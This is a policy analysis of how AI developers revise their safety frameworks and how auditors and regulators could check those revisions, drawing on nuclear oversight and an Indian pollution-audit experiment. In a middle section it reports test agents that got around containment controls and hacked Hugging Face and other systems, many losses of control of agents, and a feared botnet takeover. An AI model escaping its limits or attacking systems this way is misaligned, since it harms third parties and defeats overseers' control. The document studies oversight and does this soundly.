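OpenAI published the second version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, before any of these laws applied. The company cut its four levels of risk to two, "high" and "critical". It stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and said it would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules and other policies. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

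The list of changes that OpenAI published with the new version was incomplete. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at the company, compared the versions and pointed out that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular use). The list did not mention this. The omission may have been an oversight, and Adler otherwise welcomed the update. Still, a change in which models a company tests is harder to call minor than most of the listed changes.

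A company that writes its own list of changes decides which changes to point out to readers. OpenAI's list may have made the change it left out harder to find, because most people who read such a list will not compare the documents. Adler had the unusual advantage of knowing what the old requirement meant in practice. An automatic comparison of the two texts would have shown anyone the deletion, although in a heavily rewritten document it would have appeared among hundreds of others.

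Google DeepMind issued the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. It also expanded its coverage of models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct or shut them down, and extended safety reviews to some large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research. The company gave general reasons for the changes, citing what it had learned from applying earlier versions and working with outside experts.

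These changes mostly broadened the framework, and a company can easily justify stricter rules. The blog post announcing them naturally dealt mainly with the additions. To find out whether anything had become weaker, a reader would have had to compare the old and new versions.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own five months later. Both companies had access to much the same research, and both gave reasons for their changes. A regulator could usefully have asked each company to respond to the other's reasons. No law assigned anyone that task in 2025, and SB 53 still does not, because a developer meets the 30-day duty by publishing a justification, however thin. As with nuclear change summaries, a vague justification is also the safest for the company.

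### Changing the reading and not the text

A developer can change what its framework requires without editing its text. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework requires at that level.

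OpenAI told the magazine that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said it read the framework as not requiring the safeguards in question for this model. The state would not comment.

If the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI may well have complied. But the company wrote the sentence itself, and it chose between the possible meanings when it had a finished model ready to release. An engineer at a nuclear plant can also choose a convenient reading of "more than minimal", but the NRC wrote that phrase, and its inspectors can dispute the engineer's reading. By contrast, OpenAI has a better claim than anyone else to know what its framework was supposed to mean.

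None of this triggered the duty to publish a justification, because the text had not changed. It is also unclear whether the duty would apply if OpenAI rewrote the sentence to match its reading. The company could call the rewrite a clarification and post it without giving reasons. The Midas Project would presumably call it a material modification that weakened a safeguard after the fact. Both descriptions would be defensible, and SB 53 offers no way to choose between them. Publishing an explanation of the disputed reading before the release would have been more useful than rewriting the sentence later under either description.

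### California's action against OpenAI

The first major state case against a developer over the safety of its testing arose from an incident, not from a framework change. According to the state's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 of OpenAI's autonomous AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing experimental models that should have stayed inside its research environment. It has told investigators that it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

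California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) added that the office was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

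The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law on public nuisance, so the case does not appear to rest on SB 53. In a passage of the introduction about misleading assurances, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This resembles a claim that the company broke its framework, but the allegation does not name the Preparedness Framework. The state might still use SB 53 indirectly, since a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

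The state asks for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, rather than SB 53's maximum of $1 million. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement to every customer. The state also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to end the practices. Those orders could constrain OpenAI much more than a fine of this size.

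The definitions in SB 53 may help explain why the state chose older laws. A catastrophic risk under the act involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, which is serious for those customers but far below these thresholds. The Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold, so the state can argue about what OpenAI told the public without first proving that a catastrophe was possible.

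OpenAI gave its account of the attack on 26 August, before the subpoena. It acknowledged that models undergoing cybersecurity tests had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and had compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. It promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring, and said that the incident had not affected customer data or its services. Johnson (2026) asked the company for comment on the suit, but *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, published the same day, included no reply.

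Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. By the state's account, the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, California had to go to court for the kind of material an NRC inspector gets on request. SB 53 does not require a developer to record why it thought a change in its testing was consistent with its framework, so even a complete answer to a subpoena might not contain those reasons.

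## External auditors in place of inspectors

An NRC inspector who doubts a plant's change determination can ask for the file and question the engineer who wrote it. The states that regulate AI developers have hardly anyone to do this. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Before Illinois passed its act, the law firm Akerman pointed out that neither California nor New York had a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework.

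A state could build an inspectorate, but it would have to compete with developers for specialists. A developer's internal audit team could start sooner and knows the company better, but its members, like the FAA's unit members, work for the firm whose decisions they judge. Most proposals therefore call for an external auditor, a body outside both the firm and the regulator that checks the firm's compliance and reports on it.

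### What the auditor would check

Suppose a developer makes 40 edits to its safety framework in a year and keeps a log of them. The auditor would check that the log is complete, that the developer classified each edit by its own stated test, and that it described each one truthfully.

To check the log, the auditor compares every version of the framework word by word, along with the internal documents that determine how it applies, such as those that set pass marks for safety tests. If the log lists 40 edits and the comparison finds 43, three are missing from the log. This is the hardest part of the job, because the auditor has to look for changes that nobody wrote down. A nuclear inspector who reads only the 50.59 file will similarly miss maintenance work that nobody recognised as a change.

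The auditor checks the classification by applying the developer's test for a material change to each edit, preferably before seeing how the developer classified it. This only works if the developer wrote the test down beforehand. If neither the law nor the developer has defined "material", the auditor can only report that there was no standard to check against.

The last step is to compare the published reason for a change with the internal record. If a developer says it cut the number of outside testing teams because their work overlapped, but its staff's emails about the cut were only about a release date, the published reason is probably false.

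Other reviews of AI developers serve different purposes. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. Both differ from testing a model.

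| Type of check | Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of change determinations | Did the developer log, classify and describe each framework change correctly? | Framework versions, change log, approvals, internal messages |
| Compliance review | Does the developer do what its framework promises? | Internal procedures, release decisions, interviews |
| Adequacy review | Would the framework keep risks low enough if the developer followed it? | Analysis of threats, expert judgement |
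| Model evaluation | What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? | Tests of the model |

A developer could delete a promise to pause training, log the deletion as a material change and give the true reason for it. It would then pass the audit of its change determinations, and it would pass a compliance review the next day because the promise would no longer apply. Only an adequacy review would assess whether the developer should have kept the promise.

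### What laws and bills require

From 1 January 2028, an Illinois act will require large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the act's section on frameworks, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditor must report whether the developer complied, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority.

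Law firms describe the scope of the audits differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* refers to audits "examining model risks and mitigations", which sounds like technical testing. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls them compliance audits, which fits the wording of the act better. If they are compliance audits, the auditor would presumably also have to check whether the developer had justified its material modifications, but would have no legal definition of "material" to apply.

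The developer can redact whatever it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security before sending the auditor's report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It must also publish the redacted version with a summary, and explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward but, as DLA Piper notes, the act gives no state body an explicit right to it. The attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one.

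Crowell & Moring report that the independence requirement bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. An auditor therefore cannot own the developer's shares, but it still wants to be hired again next year, and the developer chooses whom to hire.

New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement in the original RAISE Act, but it was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed successor would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models, and potentially limit the computing power they use. Licensing auditors would also let New York revoke their licences,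 which Illinois has no obvious way to do.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in Congress, would have the federal government license "independent verification organizations" for developers to hire, and Virginia has told its officials to study such a system. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that any federal standard Illinois accepts in place of its own act must require audits at least as rigorous as the state's.

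*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers that sign the EU Code of Practice must undergo independent external evaluations of their models, at least if they can find qualified assessors. Such an evaluator might learn a lot about a model without reading the framework's changelog. The AI Office receives the changelog, so Europe has less need of an auditor to review it, provided that the office assigns someone to do so.

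California does not require audits. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) calls for the state to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The trust the state's law places in developers depends on such checks.

### How a compliance review could work

Some developers have gone further than the law requires. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an Emirati AI company, had committed to commissioning outside reviews of whether they follow their own frameworks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, has reviewed Anthropic's methods and evidence for a report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. In another review, METR read an unredacted safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. An Illinois auditor could usefully do the same, since outsiders will otherwise have to rely on the developer's account of what it removed.

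Brundage and colleagues found that most outside work still measures what models can do and seldom verifies what companies claim, partly because the claims are too vague. The developer usually negotiates the terms privately and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

Homewood and colleagues set out how a company could arrange a compliance review. They compare six kinds of reviewer, including the four largest accounting firms, law firms and specialist AI evaluators. The accounting firms have a lot of experience in compliance work but know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR know the models but had never done a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues favour having an accounting firm lead the review, with specialists as subcontractors.

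A reviewer also needs something specific to check, and many framework commitments are loose, such as a promise that the company "may" consult outside experts. The company can translate each commitment into controls that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. For framework changes, one control might be that a named manager classifies every edit before publication. The reviewer then tests a random selection of the controls. This costs more than grading the framework as written, and rigid controls can become outdated, but it leaves the reviewer less room to accept a convenient interpretation.

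In the least demanding version of an external audit, an accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, and the company announces only that a review took place. A more ambitious, annual version adds an evaluation firm, internal procedures and staff interviews. The company also commits to delaying certain actions, such as releases, if it fails in a few key areas. An audit of change determinations would need to be close to the more ambitious version, because board minutes are unlikely to show that edits are missing from the log.

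The proposals draw on audit practice in other industries, not on trials at AI developers, so some of the difficulties may be larger than they look. For example, employees might not tell a reviewer what they know if a bad result would delay a release that affects the value of their shares.

### How much an auditor can rule out

Two auditors could both report no problems even if one read only what the company supplied and the other searched for what it left out. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how thoroughly an auditor looked. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

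| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Several months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment |
| 3: high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
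| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Level 1 auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and would probably accept a log of 40 edits as complete. Level 2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, interview staff in several departments, and compare policy with practice in the areas they sample, so they would have a fair chance of finding the three missing edits. An auditor of change determinations therefore needs the scepticism of level 2.

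But such an auditor would not need most of the model testing in these levels, so the work should cost less. The NRC allows five hours for a 50.59 review. At that rate, an auditor would take 200 hours to read all 40 edits. Searching for unlogged changes would take more time, but a single developer makes so few framework changes that the auditor could read them all and avoid the sampling problems that nuclear inspectors face.

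In January 2026, the paper described level 1 as achievable immediately and projected that level 2 would become feasible by the middle of the year and level 3 no earlier than 2027. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or might sell audits, so they stand to gain if the market grows. They still discuss its problems openly, including who pays.

They also want audit conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. An audit from March may be of little use in judging a framework that the developer rewrites in May. If the certificate lapsed with each material change, the developer would have a reason to have the new version checked, but also a reason to classify the change as immaterial.

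### What happened when auditors stopped working for the client

Auditors have a reason to be lenient with clients who choose and pay them. The best causal evidence comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues conducted with the state's pollution regulator and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The experiment covered all 473 plants due for third-party audits in two industrial regions.

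Under the existing system, each plant hired an auditor to measure its pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. Despite these sensible safeguards, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported, since plants paid about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around $800.

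The researchers randomly put about half the plants under a new system with four parts:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
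- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate earned $700.

Late in the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit for airborne soot and other fine particles, but the engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

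The new system reduced that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them. The false reports under the old system thus came largely from the auditors' incentives rather than from a few dishonest firms.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits, mostly because they discharged cleaner water. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11, so a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance.

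Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its power for a small breach, but usually did so, or threatened to, when pollution exceeded ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even after an honest audit.

The experiment cannot show which of the four parts contributed most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years if the engineers who made the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

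### A market with a handful of clients

Gujarat certified its auditors and their audits were still corrupted, so licensing alone, as in New York's proposal, is unlikely to make AI auditors honest. Illinois's ban on financial interests also does not remove the incentive that corrupted the Gujarat audits, which was the hope of further work from the client.

Random assignment could work with five AI developers as well as with 473 plants. If a public body assigns auditors, an auditor cannot win next year's contract by being lenient. But a developer can reward an auditor in other ways. Many of the best-qualified organisations also evaluate new models and depend on developers for access to them. An organisation that embarrassed a developer in an audit might have to wait longer for the next model. A regulator would have to keep auditing and model evaluation separate, or guarantee evaluators access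 that the developer cannot withdraw.

Frequent reassignment would also be wasteful, since an auditor may need months to learn how a developer makes decisions. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when getting to know a client takes a lot of work.

Paying auditors from a central pool is the easiest part to copy. Ten audits at $1 million each would cost $10 million a year, which a small levy on companies with annual revenues above $500 million could cover. Brundage and colleagues did not recommend a particular payment system but wanted progress on alternatives to client payment by the end of 2026. The act Illinois passed in July keeps the usual arrangement, in which the developer hires the auditor.

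Paying auditors from a pool would also prevent any single developer from threatening an audit firm's income. Auditors in other fields try not to earn more than 10 or 15 per cent of their fees from one client. A firm whose only work was auditing five developers for equal fees would get 20 per cent from each if they paid it directly.

Back-checks are harder to transfer. Two engineers who measure the same chimney a few days apart should get similar numbers, but two honest auditors may disagree on whether an edit is material. A second auditor can more firmly establish whether the log omits an edit, or whether internal emails contradict the published reason. With so few developers, a regulator could repeat part of every audit, instead of one in five. But it would have too few audits to look for suspicious patterns the way the researchers did in Gujarat, where they had more than 13,000 reported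 readings.

An auditor's reputation protects the public only if someone is likely to discover a false report, so it depends on the back-checks. Some people expect reputation to solve the problem in a small market, where one exposed false report could ruin a well-known auditor. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have better incentives, but add that American experience shows these incentives are not enough without oversight. Homewood and colleagues point out that an auditor in a concentrated market also has more to lose from upsetting a large client.

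Better audits change behaviour only if someone acts on them. The pollution regulator received the auditors' readings and could close a plant. Illinois officials will receive a report that the developer has redacted, and the penalties they can seek are small compared with a large developer's revenue. A developer might reasonably worry more about how its customers will react to the published version.

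### Few qualified people, and many secrets

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, many of them in government institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 staff. If every developer needed a demanding audit at once, the existing organisations could not do them all.

Technical expertise matters less for reviewing change determinations than for testing models. An experienced compliance auditor can compare versions, trace approvals and check dates without knowing how to train a model. The auditor would need a specialist to assess technical edits, such as a new definition of a capability level in an appendix, but perhaps only for a few days.

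The small number of specialists also makes independence harder. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' risk summaries. Such moves are normal in a young field, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year has a conflict of interest that rules on fees won't remove. Financial auditors often observe a cooling-off period before they can join a client. A long cooling-off period in AI might exclude too many qualified people, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of developers could instead take narrow technical roles under an independent lead auditor.

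Developers reasonably worry about letting outsiders read their files. Homewood and colleagues cite a case in which an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. An AI developer also holds model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which a thief could copy and run.

An auditor of change determinations would not need the model's weights. The most sensitive documents would probably be test questions, pass marks and security plans, which the auditor could read in a supervised room at the company, without taking copies. Banks and defence contractors already let auditors in on these terms. Because the developer could still use secrecy as an excuse, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors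 can. For example, if the developer withholds the emails behind a change, the auditor should not certify that its published reason was true.

### Credit the developer has not earned

A developer that passes an audit will want to publicize the result. It could truthfully announce that "independent auditors found that we comply with our safety framework" even if it had removed half its commitments that year, as long as it had logged each removal correctly. Few people will read past that headline, which sounds like a claim that the company's models are safe.

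In Gujarat, the regulator at least knew the old audits were unreliable and mostly ignored them. Customers and legislators who read a summary on a developer's website may not know how little the auditor examined. A weak audit could then do harm by making stricter oversight seem unnecessary.

Assurance levels partly address this problem by requiring the auditor to state what the audit could not have detected. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the US board that supervises accountants of public companies. It could withdraw accreditation from an auditor who wrote a careless report, but it could not stop a developer from advertising an accurate report as proof of more than it shows.

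A more direct remedy could be for the auditor's report to list every commitment the developer deleted or loosened during the year before giving an opinion on whether the developer followed the rules. The auditor would not have to judge whether those changes were wise, and the developer would find it harder to advertise the opinion without drawing attention to the list.

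## Which elements could be applied to AI framework revisions

The case for overseeing AI safety frameworks as the NRC and the FAA oversee self-approved changes has five premises:

1. Developers make too many changes for a regulator to approve each one first.
2. The record of a change lets an outsider test the developer's decision about it.
3. If the decision was wrong, the developer can still undo the change when someone finds out.
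4. The person doing the checking can get the record.
5. The sanction costs the developer more than it gained by misclassifying the change.

The argument needs all five, because even a perfect log is of little use if the auditor can't see it or if the harm happens before the auditor reads it.

### Are there too many changes to approve?

The first premise is true of nuclear plants, where a reactor unit generates about 475 screenings a year, but not of published AI frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the frameworks of twelve developers. Between January and July 2026, six of the twelve issued ten new versions, and five of those were Anthropic's.

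One revision can contain dozens of changes, so the number of versions understates the work. Zhu compared seven of the ten versions with their predecessors, and Zhu's counts add up to 288 material changes, meaning changes to what an individual commitment requires. At the five hours the NRC allows for a 50.59 review, one person could review all 288 in less than a working year. Approval takes longer because the regulator also has to hear the developer's case and write a decision. Even if it took ten times as long, about eight people could do the work in a year.

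A better reason not to require approval is that no standard exists for granting it. The NRC compares a plant's change with a safety analysis it has already accepted. No state has accepted a developer's framework as that kind of baseline, so an official asked to approve a new threshold would have to work out from scratch how much risk is tolerable. This reason would no longer apply once a regulator set a standard.

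The premise is more plausible for changes to the pass marks, test procedures and exceptions that developers keep in internal documents rather than in the framework itself. Anthropic (2026) gives an example on its policy page, from a review of the first year under its framework. Staff had replaced the tasks that the policy specified for testing a model's autonomy, although on one reading the policy had to be updated first. The company believed that the new tests were stronger, and they may well have been. But outsiders could not have found the change by comparing versions of the framework, because the text had stayed the same.

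### An invented example with 40 changes

Developers do not publish how many lower-level changes they make. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one developer logs 40 in a year and misclassifies 2 of them as too minor to explain. An auditor picks 12 at random. The chance that the first misclassified change is outside the sample is 28/40, and the chance that the second is outside it too is then 27/39. The auditor therefore reads at least one of them with probability:

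1 − (28 × 27)/(40 × 39) ≈ 52%

The chance of reading both is about 8 per cent. An auditor who finds one error would have good reason to read the other 28 files, but about half the time the auditor would find nothing and stop.

Reading all 40 at five hours each would take 200 hours, about as long as one of the NRC's new engineering inspections, which each site gets every three years. Reading the sample would take 60 hours. With the extra 140 hours, the auditor would be certain to read both errors but might not recognise them. If the auditor recognises half the errors they read, on average, the chance of catching at least one is 28 per cent with the sample and 75 per cent with the full reading.

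At this volume, sampling saves too little time to be worthwhile. Sampling would make sense if the log also covered every edit to the code that runs the tests and reached 4,000 entries, which would take 20,000 hours to read. If the developer had sorted 5 per cent of them wrongly, a random sample of 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error. The auditor would see only about 3 of the 200 errors, but would know that the developer's sorting was unreliable.

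### Can an outsider test the decision?

In April 2026, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 3.0 to 3.1. On its website, the company described two minor updates, neither of which would "significantly change the substance of the policy", along with smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu reviewed the 61 commitments in the comparison and found five material changes, of which four weakened a commitment and one added a new one.

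Both accounts could be right, because Anthropic was judging the policy as a whole and Zhu was judging each commitment. Zhu's ability to check matters for the second premise. Anthropic had published a redline, a copy with every alteration marked, which shows all five changes. A reader with only the company's written explanations would have missed one of the five and known the subject of another but not its direction.

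Most developers do not publish redlines. Across eight revisions that came with another kind of explanation, Zhu found that the explanations did not properly identify 64 per cent of the material changes. For about half of these changes, the developer named the general subject but left out the direction or the substance. For example, Microsoft reported "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" when it had gone from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to discussing them at least every twelve months.

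The omissions also tended to favour the developer. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers failed to identify 70 per cent of these changes, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened a commitment. If mentioning a change's general subject counts as identifying it, the figures fall to 33 and 30 per cent. The gap therefore comes mostly from weakenings whose subject the developer mentioned without saying how the commitment had changed.

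These figures depend heavily on one person's rules. Language models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, and Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. The models' coding often differed from Zhu's on whether an explanation had fully announced a change.

Agreement was much better on what was material. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how strongly it binds, what the developer discloses, or what happens after a given result. Two models that had not done the original coding applied this test to 50 commitments and scored 0.94 and 1.00, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is encouraging because California's law lacks a written test of this kind. The six categories could serve the same purpose for frameworks as the eight criteria do for nuclear plants,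 but they have no qualifier like "more than minimal", so they would catch many small edits.

The record of changes to a framework has to contain both what changed and why, because even a complete list of changes doesn't show whether a change was wise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that xAI's February 2025 draft used "would" where the August version used "may". They accept that developers sometimes loosen a commitment because they have learned that it was badly calibrated. Without the reasons, an outsider can't tell such a correction from backsliding.

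### Can the developer still undo it?

A developer can restore a framework's old wording in minutes but may be unable to undo what it did under the new wording. New models also appear much faster than nuclear plants change their equipment.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. By September, Zhu was using at least three later Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1), an average of one new model every 11 weeks or less. If developers reported framework changes every 24 months, as nuclear licensees do, a wrongly loosened threshold could apply to about nine releases before the regulator received a summary of the change. California's 30-day deadline would usually fall before the next release, but it could fall after the release for which the developer wanted the change.

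A developer can also revise its framework again before the justification for the previous revision is due. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 between 24 February and 8 July, at intervals of 37, 27, 27 and 43 days. Under a 30-day filing deadline, Anthropic would have replaced two of those versions before their justifications were due.

The objection is most serious when a release cannot be undone. In April 2026 Meta changed its rule for models that reach its "high" risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and said so openly in its change log. If a developer applied such a rule to a downloadable model and a reviewer later found the mitigations inadequate, nobody could recall the copies. A company that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it or add safeguards, though people may already have misused it.

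Models can also do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did in the July attack on Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is a personal worry, not a measured forecast, but if it is roughly right, a review that arrives a month late would offer no protection. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, likewise argues that transparency and verification may be too slow in an emergency, and that federal experts should have the legal authority to act.

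Late review can work for most framework changes because they affect models that do not exist yet, so a check within weeks can still correct the framework before the next release. It does not work for changes that permit something irreversible, such as releasing a model's weights or skipping a test that staff would otherwise run before release. Section 50.59 has no criterion for such changes, but a rule for AI could include one.

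### Can the checker get the record?

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it publishes to meet California's law, changed three times between December 2025 and late July 2026. The latest version has a changelog, but Zhu could not find the three earlier texts on the site that hosts the framework, so readers could not check the changelog against them. If old versions of a public document can disappear, internal test procedures will be even harder to get.

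Some developers are now offering more access than the law requires. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, so they could verify whether the company keeps its safety commitments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the company had begun working with them by November. An evaluator inside the company could notice a replaced test before anyone logged the change.

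Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects directors to the company's board, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers. The managers who wrote a report therefore can't choose a sympathetic reviewer on their own.

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from all of them. But the accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

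Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison is helpful but limited, because a bank supervisor works for an agency that can restrict the bank's business, while an embedded evaluator is there because the company agreed to it. The fourth premise is therefore true of a developer only while it chooses to cooperate.

### Does the sanction outweigh the gain?

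A developer that only just qualifies as large under California's law takes in $1 million, the law's maximum fine, in about 18 hours. If an auditor samples 12 of 40 changes, each change has a 30 per cent chance of selection, so the expected fine for misclassifying one is at most $300,000. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act, 3 per cent of turnover, would cost the same company 11 days' revenue.

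However, the gain from misclassifying a change may also be small. A nuclear plant that wrongly screens out a change avoids a licence amendment, but a California developer can make the change either way. If it calls a material edit immaterial, it only avoids publishing a justification. For most edits, that is worth far less than $300,000, but it could be worth much more for an embarrassing change made just before a major release, because the developer avoids the publicity.

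So the fifth premise may hold for routine edits, but mainly because the law requires so little. Its sanction discourages developers from weakening a commitment quietly, but not openly. If the law required approval for weakening changes, misclassifying one could save a developer weeks of delay, and even the smallest of these companies takes in about $9.6 million a week. Fines would have to rise with the amount a developer could gain this way.

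### What a statute or an auditor could do

State laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require AI developers to hold a licence, so none of these states can suspend a developer's licence. The table shows how this limit affects each part of the oversight.

| Element | Could a statute require it? | Could an auditor do it by contract? | What it would lack without a licence to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
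| Decision log | Yes, including changes the developer considers immaterial | Yes, if the developer agrees to keep one | A developer with no log could keep releasing models |
| Change summary | Yes, as a redline or a list giving each change's direction | Yes, by comparing versions | Nobody could hold up a release over a missing entry |
| Sample or full reading | Yes, by setting who reads and how much | Yes | A wrong decision could stay in effect after the auditor reported it |
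| Audit of the deciding unit | Yes | Yes, if staff can speak privately | The unit could go on deciding after a bad report |
| Fine | Yes | No, beyond any payment the contract sets | The developer could pay and keep the change |
| Withdrawal of the privilege | Yes, if someone else can approve changes | Only if the developer agrees in advance | The regulator would need a court order to enforce it |

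Requiring the log would add the least work. For each edit, a developer could record the date, the old and new wording, the reason, the name of the person who classified it, and which of the six headings it touched. At half an hour each, 40 entries a year would take 20 hours. The log should cover the internal documents that determine how the framework applies, and the law should require developers to keep every old version.

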